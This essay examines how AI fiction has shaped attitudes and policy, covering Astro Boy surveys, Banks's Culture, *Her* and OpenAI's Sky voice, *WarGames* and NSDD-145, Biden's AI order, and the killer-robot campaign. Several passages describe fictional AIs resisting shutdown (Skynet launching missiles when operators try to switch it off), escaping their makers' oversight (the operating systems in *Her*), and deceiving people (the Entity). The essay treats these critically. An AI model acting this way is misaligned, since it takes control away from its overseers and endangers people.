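*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese a picture of a street-cleaning robot about a meter long and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. Both groups were broadly willing, but the Japanese slightly less so, averaging 5.44 on a seven-point scale against the Germans' 5.74. The Japanese also reported more fear and felt more physically threatened, though they expected to enjoy the encounter more. Any goodwill that Astro Boy created may not extend to a plain cleaning machine.

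Two studies compared what people report with how they react under time pressure. MacDorman and colleagues recruited 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. When asked directly, both groups preferred people to robots, but among men the preference was about half a point weaker in Osaka on a seven-point scale. The participants then pressed keys to sort silhouettes of robots and humans together with pleasant and unpleasant words. People sort faster when they already associate the two categories that share a key. Both groups associated pleasantness more with humans than with robots, and the two countries did not differ. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, found the same pattern in 669 Japanese and Dutch participants. The Japanese gave more positive answers, but the timed test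 showed no difference.

One possible reason is that Japanese people see their country as friendly to robots and answer accordingly. Astro Boy could have helped create that self-image without changing how anyone feels about an actual robot. MacDorman and colleagues caution that the timed test doesn't necessarily reveal true beliefs either, because it also picks up associations that people absorb from their culture. This makes the test rather useful for studying the influence of fiction. In a second version, with weapons in place of pleasant words, the Americans linked robots with weapons more strongly than the Japanese did. This fits the idea that stories influence these associations, but armed robots in American films would explain the difference as well as a kind robot in Japanese comics.

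Opinion polls about AI, as opposed to robots, do show less concern in Japan than in many other countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries in which about half of American adults were more concerned than excited, against a median of 34%. According to The National (2025), Japan was among the least concerned countries, along with South Korea, India, Israel, Nigeria and Turkey. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found that 12% of young Japanese considered the dangers of AI "very serious", against 40% of young Americans. But the figure was also 12% in Thailand and 13% in Italy, and Astro Boy is unlikely to explain all three.

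None of these comparisons separates people who grew up with Astro Boy from people who did not, so none of them tests the claim. Other differences between the countries could produce the same pattern. For example, MacDorman and colleagues point out that Japanese companies retrained workers whose jobs went to robots, while American ones more often dismissed them. The claim may hold better for people who build robots. Several Japanese professors and students said in interviews that robot heroes in manga had first drawn them to the field, although some of their colleagues did not believe it.

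### Minds that find people interesting

Banks, a Scottish novelist, set most of his science fiction in the Culture, a civilization of thirty trillion people who live for three or four centuries without money, laws or compulsory work. The series began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. The Culture's most powerful citizens are the Minds, AIs that run its starships and vast ring-shaped habitats called Orbitals. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) tried to explain why this society holds together.

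His account starts with life in space, where a ship or habitat far from any planet has to support itself. A distant government has trouble controlling it, and those aboard depend on one another to stay alive. The Culture's AIs appeared at about the time its people moved into space, and the two struggled to survive there together. Earlier AIs designed later ones, within broad limits, "to want to live, to want to experience, to desire to understand". Simpler machines with no inner life do the drudgery, so the conscious AIs have no grievance over work.

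Banks also considers the danger of a machine that fills the galaxy with copies of itself. He thinks an AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring, because a universe that held only copies would leave it nothing to learn.

This argument is sound only for a mind that can be bored. Banks's Minds can be bored because their designers made them curious, so their design keeps people safe. People must have built the first AIs, so the same question arises about how those were designed. Banks addresses it only in an aside, saying that an AI's software "may be amenable to optimization" to make it willing to deal with its creators. He takes for granted a solution to the problem that AI alignment researchers spend their careers on, which is how to get an AI to want what its makers intend.

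Banks's Culture novels show in great detail how people and AI live together, but they leave out the AI release that led to this arrangement, because Banks was interested in the Culture fully formed. He wrote that its founding was harder and more troubled than the later calm suggests, but gave no details. When Jude Roberts (2014) asked him in an interview how much conflict that history contained, he answered, "A lot, probably," and added, "I've never worked it out."

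In the Culture, the people have changed as well as the machines, and virtually everyone carries engineered genes. Banks joked that a humanoid species with no real greed, paranoia or bigotry was already a lot for readers to accept, even before he explained the fake physics behind his starships. He told Roberts that our own species might need genetic changes to become like that, and would then have to develop AIs "and let them be themselves; another big ask".

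### Whether the people are pets

Banks wrote that the Culture's starships do not need people, and that the humans aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". According to an essay in Lawyers, Guns & Money, some of the novels' characters and some readers conclude that all the Culture's citizens are well-kept pets. Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies because he cannot stand a society run by machines.

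Unlike pets, citizens of the Culture can vote, secede and emigrate. Any of them may call a referendum, in which each human and machine has one vote. When the Culture voted to go to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, the minority declared itself neutral and seceded, taking whole Orbitals and many ships. People may also emigrate, but they lose access to the Culture's technology.

All of this works only while the Minds allow it. An Orbital's controlling AI usually carries out the result of a vote, and aboard ship even the most arrogant craft will, in Banks's words, "at least pretend to listen". The citizens are like a dog whose owner always opens the door when it scratches, except that they understand the arrangement. Unlike the people under Asimov's secretive Machines, they know who runs their world, and they can argue about it.

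*Look to Windward* (2000) complicates the objection that the Culture's humans are the Minds' pets. The essay in Lawyers, Guns & Money argues that the Minds are captives of the society that made them. The human citizens live in idle plenty and need to feel that they deserve it, so the Minds reform other civilizations on their behalf, by force if necessary. Doing this leaves one Mind so damaged that it kills itself. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* also finds dark places in this liberal utopia, and perhaps the seeds of its own critique. On this view, the humans still shape what the Minds want, which pets don't do for their owners. But they would have no way to stop a Mind that came to want something else.

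### An operating system that leaves

In *Her*, the AI is released as an ordinary consumer product. Theodore Twombly, who writes other people's love letters for a living, is putting off his divorce when he sees an advertisement for the first conscious operating system. He buys it, answers a few setup questions, and hears its voice, performed by Scarlett Johansson. The system reads a book of baby names in a fraction of a second and chooses to be called Samantha.

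Samantha sorts Theodore's email, laughs at his jokes and falls in love with him. His friends take the news calmly, and one couple invites them on a double date. When he asks whether she is talking to anyone else, he is shocked to learn that she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. Meanwhile, the operating systems have together written an upgrade that frees them from physical hardware, and soon they all say goodbye and leave. Theodore writes a letter of apology to his former wife and sits on the roof with his neighbor Amy, who has lost an AI friend of her own.

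While it lasts, the coexistence works because Samantha is kind and the people around Theodore treat her as a person. Theodore also learns from it, and his letter to his wife is the first honest one he writes for himself. The film is much vaguer about the machines. Element Software, which sells them, hardly appears after the advertisement, and nobody there seems to notice that its products are talking to one another and rewriting themselves, or tries to stop them. Samantha has read all of Theodore's correspondence, and her only misuse of it is to send his best letters to a publisher without asking, which turns out to be a kindness.

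The makers of the AIs in *Her* lose control as completely as Forbin does in *Colossus*. The machines in the two stories want different things, but *Her* gives no reason why thousands of rapidly changing minds should all want something harmless. By having the AIs leave, Jonze also avoids the harder story of people having to live beside minds that have outgrown them.

### What the builders of AI took from the Culture

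Several people who run AI companies have named the Culture as a future they would like. Elon Musk named SpaceX's floating rocket-landing platforms after Culture ships, including *Of Course I Still Love You*. In 2018 he described himself on Twitter as a "utopian anarchist" of the kind in Banks's novels, and in his 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak he recommended the novels as the best picture of a future with AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast in 2024 that *Consider Phlebas* had influenced him when he was a young game designer.

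Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further by drawing an argument from the books. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) ends by discussing *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture visits a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through an elaborate board game. The man defeats the emperor, which Amodei takes to show that the Culture's values can win even in a contest designed by a ruthless society. Banks chose the outcome, so it is fictional evidence in Yudkowsky's sense. Amodei had already argued the point on other grounds, however, so his essay depends little on the novel.

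By the standards for policy claims, this shows only that the founders know the books and want others to know it, not that any of them built a system differently because of Banks. They have also been selective in what they take from the books. The Culture has no private property, and Banks described it to Roberts as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and said he pretty much despised American libertarianism.

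### The voice called Sky

*Her* is the clearest case of a hopeful story affecting a product. In September 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the film as "prophetic" about how people would use AI. That same month he asked Johansson to lend her voice to ChatGPT, and she declined. On 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could chat aloud, laugh and cope with interruptions, and Altman posted the single word "her" that day.

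Many listeners thought that Sky, the voice in the demonstration, sounded like Johansson. OpenAI withdrew it within a week. Johansson then said in a statement that she had been "shocked, angered" to hear a voice so "eerily similar" to hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference. She said Altman had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration, but the company had gone ahead before they could talk. Her lawyers asked OpenAI to explain in detail how it had made the voice. Altman apologized for not communicating better, but said that Sky was another actress's voice and that OpenAI had never meant it to resemble Johansson's.

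OpenAI said it had recorded Sky's actress in the summer of 2023, before Altman approached Johansson, and *The Washington Post* reported documents and interviews that supported this. The actress's agent told the newspaper that OpenAI had mentioned neither Johansson nor the film. At the request of the American broadcaster NPR, a laboratory at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than 98% of them, but the analysis often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as more similar still. There is therefore no good evidence that OpenAI hired an imitator, though there is good evidence that the film influenced the offer to Johansson and the way Altman presented the product, because he made the connection himself in a post.

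OpenAI delayed the new voice mode and released it widely that September with nine other voices, and Sky did not return. Johansson had called for legislation to protect people's likenesses, and the dispute drew attention to a bill that American senators had already drafted. The NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and image. The senators published a draft in October 2023 and introduced the bill in July 2024 and again in 2025.

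When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, some users grieved for it as they would for a friend, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. The episode resembled the end of *Her*, except that Samantha chooses to leave. TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI* suggests that decades of friendly machines in fiction may have blinded people to what chatbots are. That is possible, but the grieving users had also spent months talking to something that answered warmly, and people can become attached to that without having seen *Her*.

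### What the makers did, and what the plot did for them

A story about a good AI can teach something about safety if the good outcome depends on something the makers did. One way to check is to ask whether the story would still end well without that action. Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" passes this test because the robot becomes dangerous once the company shortens the First Law. *Her* fails it because nothing on screen would change whether Element Software had built its product with great care or none.

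In *Astro Boy*, Atom would have stayed in the circus without Ochanomizu, so adoption and legal rights do change his life. But they do not explain his kindness, which came before them. Anyone who relied on a loving home to make a real robot safe would be assuming that the robot was already disposed to respond to love.

The Culture stories are the most useful of the three because Banks considered how AIs might fail. A few of the Culture's AIs turn out badly, and the others let such a machine choose between a redesign that makes it cooperate, a more limited role and a supervised exile. A human murderer gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to prevent another killing. These safety measures assume that some minds will go wrong however well their designers work. They also need a sound majority of Minds to enforce them. If every Mind had the same design flaw, none could correct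 the others, and people could not do it either.

All three stories skip the period when the makers don't yet know what they have built. Tenma runs no trial before he sells Atom, Element Software ships a conscious mind to anyone who can pay, and the Culture's early AIs are nine thousand years in the past. Real developers do most of their safety work in that period, when they test a system they don't fully understand and decide whether to release it. A hopeful story could cover it too, with makers who find a fault, delay the release and turn out to have been right to wait.

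These stories show in detail how people and AI might live together. They raise questions that disaster stories never get to, such as whether a robot should have legal rights, what people would do all day if machines did everything better, and how it would feel to love something that is also talking to thousands of others. Banks did not claim to know how humanity would reach such a society. He told Roberts that we might "stumble our way blindly, unthinkingly into utopia", possibly with the help of AIs more decent than we are, but in the same interview he said that if he were a betting man he would side with the cynics.

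## WarGames and Mission: Impossible: two films that presidents watched

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, the presidential retreat, in 1983, and Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* there in 2023. Both films are about a dangerous computer, and each president later signed an order about the technology involved. Journalists have credited both films with changing policy. The evidence is much stronger for *WarGames*, though the most important parts of it depend on a single reporter.

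### A war computer with a telephone line

*WarGames* goes through all five stages of a release story. Stephen Falken, a scientist who now lives in hiding, once built a computer that learns by playing games, and the American military uses it under the name WOPR to plan nuclear war. In a surprise drill early in the film, more than a fifth of missile officers do not turn their launch keys. The release happens when officials decide to take the officers out of the silos and connect WOPR to the missiles, over the objections of the general in command. They do this because they trust the machine more than their own men.

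In *WarGames*, a schoolboy named David Lightman has his computer dial phone numbers to find a games company. He accidentally reaches WOPR, a military computer. He gets in with a password that its designer, Falken, left behind, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR keeps playing after he hangs up, and screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, show Soviet missiles that do not exist.

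In the reckoning, the general holds his fire, and WOPR starts working out the launch codes to finish the game by itself. David makes it play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates every nuclear war it can devise, finds no winner in any of them, and gives up. In the settlement, which lasts a few seconds, WOPR suggests a nice game of chess. The film fits the cautionary pattern because disaster is only narrowly avoided.

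Like Colossus, WOPR controls a nuclear arsenal and does what its makers built it to do. But *WarGames* adds a second danger, because the makers have also left the machine open to anyone who can connect to it by telephone.

The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, heard about both dangers from people who dealt with them. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, complaining over a drink that the Defense Department was always trying to speed things up by getting "humans out of the loop". Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the military, told the writers how a boy might get into NORAD's computer. It was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but some officers wanted to work from home at weekends and left a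 way in.

### From Camp David to a directive

Lasker also arranged a screening for the president. The Reagans had often come to his parents' dinner parties when he was a boy, so he called Nancy Reagan's office. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the White House's official log, lists "War Games" at Camp David on Saturday 4 June, the day after it opened in cinemas.

The standard account of what came next is the journalist Fred Kaplan's *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), which drew on interviews and papers in the Reagan Library. On Wednesday 8 June, Reagan met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*, and told them the whole plot while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's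 highest-ranking military officer, "Could something like this really happen?"

Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." In Kaplan's account, the question set off 15 months of memos and studies, which ended when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984.

The White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) begins by observing that telephone networks and computers were merging and that foreign powers were already exploiting both. Reagan ordered agencies to secure every system that handled classified information and to protect other sensitive government information in proportion to the threat. He created a steering group of senior officials under his national security adviser, with a committee below it to write the detailed rules.

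He made the secretary of defense responsible for carrying out those rules. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, became "national manager", with authority to test government systems for weaknesses and approve security standards.

Reagan's officials acted on the risk of someone breaking into a computer over a telephone line. The published text does not cover nuclear launches or how much a computer may decide on its own, and it does not address Hartinger's complaint, which is the one closest to the idea of AI release.

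The directive is narrower than Kaplan's account, which says it put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including business and personal ones. The text tells the government to encourage and advise private companies, and to assist them where appropriate, but gives it no power to command them. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, still did not want a spy agency setting the rules for civilian computers. In 1987 Congress passed his Computer Security Act, which gave the National Bureau of Standards responsibility for unclassified federal systems.

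The government did form the directive's committee, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, which issued its own governing procedures. MEL Magazine makes the opposite mistake when it reports that privacy concerns kept the committee from ever being formed. The government issued a revised version of the directive in July 1990.

### How much of the story depends on Kaplan

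Part of the story was in print 25 years before his article. Lou Cannon (1991), who had covered Reagan for decades, describes the same scene with the cue cards in *The Reagan Presidency*, though in his version the president's change of mood fascinated the congressmen. Cannon writes that Reagan's face lit up as he described the young hero, "He had tied into NORAD!" He puts the meeting two days after the screening, which would be the Monday. The White House log lists no such meeting that day, but it lists arms control meetings with members of Congress on the Tuesday and the Wednesday, so the discrepancy is minor.

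The later steps have less support, as a comparison with the official records makes clear.

| Step in the story | Who tells it | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan watches the film | Kaplan, Cannon and others | The log lists it on 4 June |
| He retells the plot to members of Congress | Kaplan and Cannon | Meetings on 7 and 8 June, without a note of what anyone said |
| He asks Vessey whether it could happen | Kaplan | No mention in Reagan's diary |
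| Vessey reports back a week later | Kaplan | No separate meeting with Vessey in the log for 15 or 16 June, but a National Security Council meeting on the 16th that he could have attended |
| The question leads to NSDD-145 | Kaplan | A working group from 29 August 1983, with no mention of the film |

Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 8 June covers the congressional leaders, a basketball team and the latest polls, but doesn't mention *WarGames* or Vessey. His entry for the Camp David weekend describes riding, bad weather and homework. These omissions are weak evidence because he summarized whole days in a paragraph, though he did sometimes write about films. Gizmodo recounts his diary entry that October about *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys a city in Kansas.

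Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans, remembers the film's effect differently. He wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that it was the only film he knew to affect Reagan's thinking in office, but that it reinforced Reagan's views without changing them. His account is about Reagan's worry that a nuclear war could start by accident, not about computer security. Weinberg also recalls that Nancy Reagan broke the silence after the film by asking, "Could that really happen?", almost the same question her husband asked Vessey four days later.

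Both memories may be right. Reagan could have feared an accidental war and also wondered whether a teenager could get into NORAD, and Cannon's quotation suggests that the break-in intrigued him. But Weinberg was not describing the meeting with Vessey, so his account neither confirms nor refutes the part of Kaplan's story that leads to the directive.

### Whether the directive needed the film

The best evidence on this point is a declassified draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). Its CIA cover note, dated 7 September that year, describes how Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council had convened a small group to rewrite a November 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. According to the note, adding computers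 to the old policy "significantly changes the scope", and the NSA's new role was controversial.

This draft dates from after the 4 June screening, so it is consistent with the claim that the film led to the directive. A president's question about hackers might have prompted the addition of computers. But nobody involved needed a film to think of adding them. The existing policy was six years old, computers were increasingly connected over telephone lines, and the NSA stood to gain authority from the change.

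Experts had also been worried for a long time. In a 1967 paper, written just before the Defense Department launched the network that preceded the internet, Ware warned that anyone with the right skills could break into shared computers and read secret files. Donald Latham, an old friend of Ware's and a former NSA analyst, was the Pentagon official who drafted Vessey's answer and, according to Kaplan, the directive's main author. He could draft the answer within a week because he had known for years that the agency was getting into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and he expected that others would one day do the same to America.

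Pressure was also building outside the White House. In August 1983, newspapers reported that young people in Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s had broken into dozens of computers by telephone, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. That October, Congress's auditors told a House committee that the government needed a comprehensive policy, according to the summary of GAO's *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983). GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found the directive broadly in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended.

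*WarGames* easily meets the first of the three standards of proof, that someone in government mentioned the story. It probably also meets the second, that the story drew attention to a problem. Reagan asked about computer break-ins because of the film, a general had to find out the answer, and a warning that specialists had repeated for 16 years reached the president. This account depends on Kaplan's reporting, but the reporting is detailed, he says what kinds of sources he used, and the dates fit.

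Nobody has shown that the film meets the third standard, changing a decision. Without the film, the government would probably still have extended its telecommunications policy to computers within a few years, given the NSA's interest, the Milwaukee break-ins and the auditors' complaints. Reagan's question may well have made this happen sooner, and it may have helped Latham get other departments to cooperate. A memo from the summer of 1983 giving the president's question as the reason for the rewrite would be strong evidence that the film changed the decision.

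Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members of Congress also showed clips from *WarGames* at committee hearings on hacking and treated it as a realistic picture of the threat. Their bills led to the first federal law against hacking, in 1984, and then to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which American prosecutors still use. These references to the film are public, so they are better documented than anything Reagan said to Vessey. But the lawmakers had already decided to hold hearings when they showed the clips, and they may have used the film as shorthand for a danger that the 414s had already shown to be real.

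The social scientist David Kirby calls it "the WarGames effect" when scientists advise on films in order to frighten the public into taking a problem seriously. The term fits Ware only loosely, because the writers came to him with questions about their plot and he answered them. His warning reached the White House because a screenwriter happened to know the first lady, so other experts could not easily do the same.

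### The Entity

The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is a conscious AI called the Entity that no longer obeys anyone. In the opening minutes it shows the crew of a Russian submarine an enemy vessel that is not there. They fire a torpedo at it, and the torpedo comes back and kills them. The Entity can falsify digital records and imitate any voice, so intelligence officers go back to typing their secrets on paper. Several governments are hunting for the two halves of a key that could give them control of the Entity, but the hero, Ethan Hunt, wants to destroy the Entity.

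The *Mission: Impossible* film skips most of how the AI was made and released. A late scene reveals that American intelligence had put the program aboard the submarine as a weapon, but audiences learn little more about who built it or what they intended. The story also ends before the consequences fully play out, because the studio saved the rest for a sequel. As a story about releasing an AI, it offers fewer lessons about safety than *WarGames*, in which viewers see officials weigh the decision and can tell what they got wrong.

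Biden watched the *Mission: Impossible* film one weekend with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed told the Associated Press that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*).

### What the White House was already doing

Biden had been concerned about AI for some time. His administration published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, with principles for the design and use of automated systems. In the months before the order, according to Boak and O'Brien, his science advisers devoted two meetings to AI, and his cabinet discussed it at two more. He questioned technology executives and campaigners about what the systems could do. At a meeting in San Francisco in June 2023, weeks before the film opened on 12 July, he told civil society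 groups to take as long as they needed.

Reed also said that Biden was alarmed at these sessions when he saw fake images of himself and his dog, read bad machine-written poetry, and heard how a program could clone a voice from three seconds of sound. On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order.

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. Developers of the most powerful AI models had to give the government their safety test results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write standards for testing systems before release, and the Commerce Department had to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Other parts covered privacy, civil rights, consumers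 and workers. Agencies had between 90 days and a year to do most of this, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

Some of the order resembles the film, since the Entity fakes voices and Biden wanted labels on fakes. But Boak and O'Brien trace that priority to the demonstrations he had seen, and to his worry that older Americans would get calls from swindlers who sounded like their relatives. The order's definition of the most powerful models is a closer match, since it includes those that might escape human control through deception. The drafters did not need the film for this idea either, because in May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

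*Dead Reckoning* therefore barely meets the lowest standard and doesn't meet the higher ones. An official mentioned the film to reporters, but there is no sign that anyone brought it up while drafting the order. The film can't have drawn Biden's attention to AI, because he was holding meetings about it before the film came out. It almost certainly didn't change his decision to sign the order, or much affect the order's contents or timing. The White House was working on the order by July and had a reason to finish it by the end of October, shortly before Vice President Kamala Harris attended a British summit on AI safety.

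The film may still have made Biden more anxious or more impatient, but Reed, who was there, suggests no more than that. The important difference is that Reagan, in Kaplan's account, responded to *WarGames* in 1983 by asking a question that his officials had to answer, while nobody has reported that Biden asked for anything because of *Mission: Impossible*.

### Why the headlines went further than Reed

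Two days after the order, Fortune ran a story with a much stronger headline, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023). It said that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign, citing Reed's remark to the Associated Press. Further down, it reports that the order was months in the making, that Biden was alarmed before he saw the film, and that nobody knew exactly when he watched it. The film site JoBlo suggested that the screening "may have offered a turning point", though it also acknowledged that he was already afraid. The Independent handled the same material better, reporting the official meetings alongside the film.

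Reed's sentence was easy to misread. It starts with "if", and it sounds like a joke about a man who had trouble getting away from the subject even on his weekend off. Once a writer drops the first half, the story becomes that a president watched a frightening film and then signed an order. The two events did happen in that sequence, so readers assume the first caused the second. A film star also makes a better headline than two meetings of a science council, especially for outlets with no new reporting to add.

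The story about Reagan had changed in a similar way. The War Zone describes Washington's serious attention to computer security as "largely born out of the movie". SlashFilm says Reagan took the film's threat seriously enough to sign a directive, but leaves out the 15 months of committee work in between. Kaplan was more careful, giving as much space to Ware and Latham as to the president. But he opened by declaring that the film had "directly influenced" policy, and others repeated that part.

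Journalists in 2023 may have used this older story as a template, in which a president watches a film, takes fright and acts. No reporter has described doing so, but this guess would help explain why so mild a remark was repeated so widely. In both cases, the aide who was in the room with the president attributed less influence to the film than the writers who later retold the story.

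## The Terminator and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons

General Hartinger complained to the writers of *WarGames* that the Pentagon kept trying to get humans out of the loop. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), the military has removed them by handing the decision to a computer called Skynet, which then tries to exterminate humanity. Since 2013, an international campaign has sought to ban real *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Newspapers often illustrate the subject with Cameron's metal skeleton. People on both sides of the debate have assumed that such images frighten the public, an assumption that political scientists have tested.

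### How Skynet gets control

The first film describes the AI's release only in dialogue. Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from 2029, explains the war in a few sentences to Sarah Connor, whose future son will lead the human resistance. He says the defense computer was "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", until it decided that all people were a threat, including those on its own side. For most of the film, a single robot hunts Sarah through Los Angeles.

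*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) fills in the history. A company called Cyberdyne fits American stealth bombers with computers so they can fly without crews. The bombers perform perfectly, so Congress pays for Skynet, which takes over strategic defense on 4 August 1997. It learns fast and becomes self-aware 25 days later. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet launches missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

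The officials make the believable mistake of treating a good record in flying aircraft as proof that the technology can be trusted with a much bigger job. They also learn how Skynet reacts to being switched off only when they try it. AI safety researchers take the shutdown problem seriously because a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before achieving it. The film attributes the danger to self-awareness, which is a poor guide to real weapons because a drone can kill the wrong person without being aware of anything.

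The sequel also gives Skynet a maker. Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne, is developing a new processor from a damaged chip that his employers keep in a vault. The chip is from the first Terminator, but when Dyson once asked where it came from, they told him not to ask. He is proud of the work and neglects his family for it. Sarah breaks into his home to kill him but can't go through with it. When he then hears what his invention will do, he protests at being judged for things he hasn't done yet. But he helps destroy his research, and dies setting off the explosion.

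Dyson repents before the release, as Victor Frankenstein does when he tears up the creature's mate, so the second film ends with some hope that people can stop in time. *Terminator 3* (2003) removes that hope and finally shows the release on screen. When a virus cripples the country's computers, the Pentagon presses a reluctant general to connect Skynet to clean up the networks. He assures his superior that people will stay in control, but the virus turns out to be Skynet itself.

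The second film also has a good Terminator, which viewers who know only the skeleton may forget. The resistance has reprogrammed it to protect Sarah's son John, and when he forbids it to kill, it shoots up a line of police cars without killing anyone. Supporters of autonomous weapons could use the scene to promote them, since it shows a machine that obeys orders and is more precise than any soldier. However, the film never explains how the resistance made the reprogramming reliable.

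### A campaign that kept its distance from the films

Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, used interviews with leading campaigners and observation at their main events to study how activists dealt with these stories. Carpenter had already described much of the campaign's history in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014). Reporters were comparing military robots to the Terminator by 2007, years before any campaign existed. In 2009, scientists and philosophers formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. One of its founders, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, doubted that a robot could tell soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require.

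When the committee asked established disarmament groups for help, they refused. They told Carpenter they worried that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, led by Human Rights Watch, began only in April 2013. If the groups gave their real reason, the films' clearest effect on the campaign was to delay it. *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), from the Estonian security institute ICDS, remarks that nearly all defense researchers are science fiction fans, but that they too long feared that admitting it would make them look less serious.

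The campaigners hesitated over the films but then chose a name that recalled them. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, told Carpenter that science fiction was "the elephant in the room", and that it worked well to mention it once and move on to the real world. Others said ordinary people understood "killer robots" immediately. Carpenter wrote in a comment on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva that the campaigners had always meant the name mainly for the media, and that it seemed to have worked.

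The campaigners otherwise mostly avoided the films. Their logo showed gears and crosshairs, and their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. With diplomats and military lawyers, they talked about "meaningful human control" and the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. When governments first met to discuss the weapons in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor, according to Carpenter, who was there. The speakers who brought up science fiction wanted to portray the campaign's case as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

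The campaigners sometimes used films. In February 2014, when a remake of *RoboCop* was in cinemas, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a piece on its website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Carpenter also publicly defended the campaign against its critics, which is a reason for some caution about the interviews, though anyone can check the logo and the speeches.

Senior American defense officials referred to the films more openly. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, recalls that General Paul Selva, then the country's second-highest military officer, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning the problem posed by adding AI to a machine that can kill. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked how America should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly.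 Work used the film to express a fear of rivals, the same fear that makes the creators of AI hurry in many release stories. People can therefore invoke the same film to support either banning the weapons or building them first.

### What happened when a survey mentioned killer robots

The campaign's critics said its name was a scare tactic. If they were right, people would oppose the weapons more when they heard them called killer robots. Carpenter tested this in 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. In a question about letting machines choose targets, the wording was "lethal robots" for half of them and "robotic weapons" for the other half. The next question was about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" for half and a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" for the other half.

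Carpenter reported in Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and a majority supported a campaign for a ban under either name. With 500 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect. But the results make it very unlikely that the name accounts for most of the opposition.

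In a second experiment, the survey asked people which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. Asking first was a form of *priming*, since it put the films in people's minds just before they gave their opinions. Kevin Young and Carpenter published the full analysis in 2018 and summarized it in Good Authority. Neither the priming nor the wording had a significant effect on the sample as a whole, even after the researchers allowed for other influences on people's attitudes.

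Only the most devoted viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger still if the film questions came first. Carpenter's early report in 2014 had found no significant effect of viewing, so this result came from a later, more detailed analysis. Because the effect is confined to a small group and emerged only in that later analysis, it needs to be replicated with new participants before anyone relies on it.

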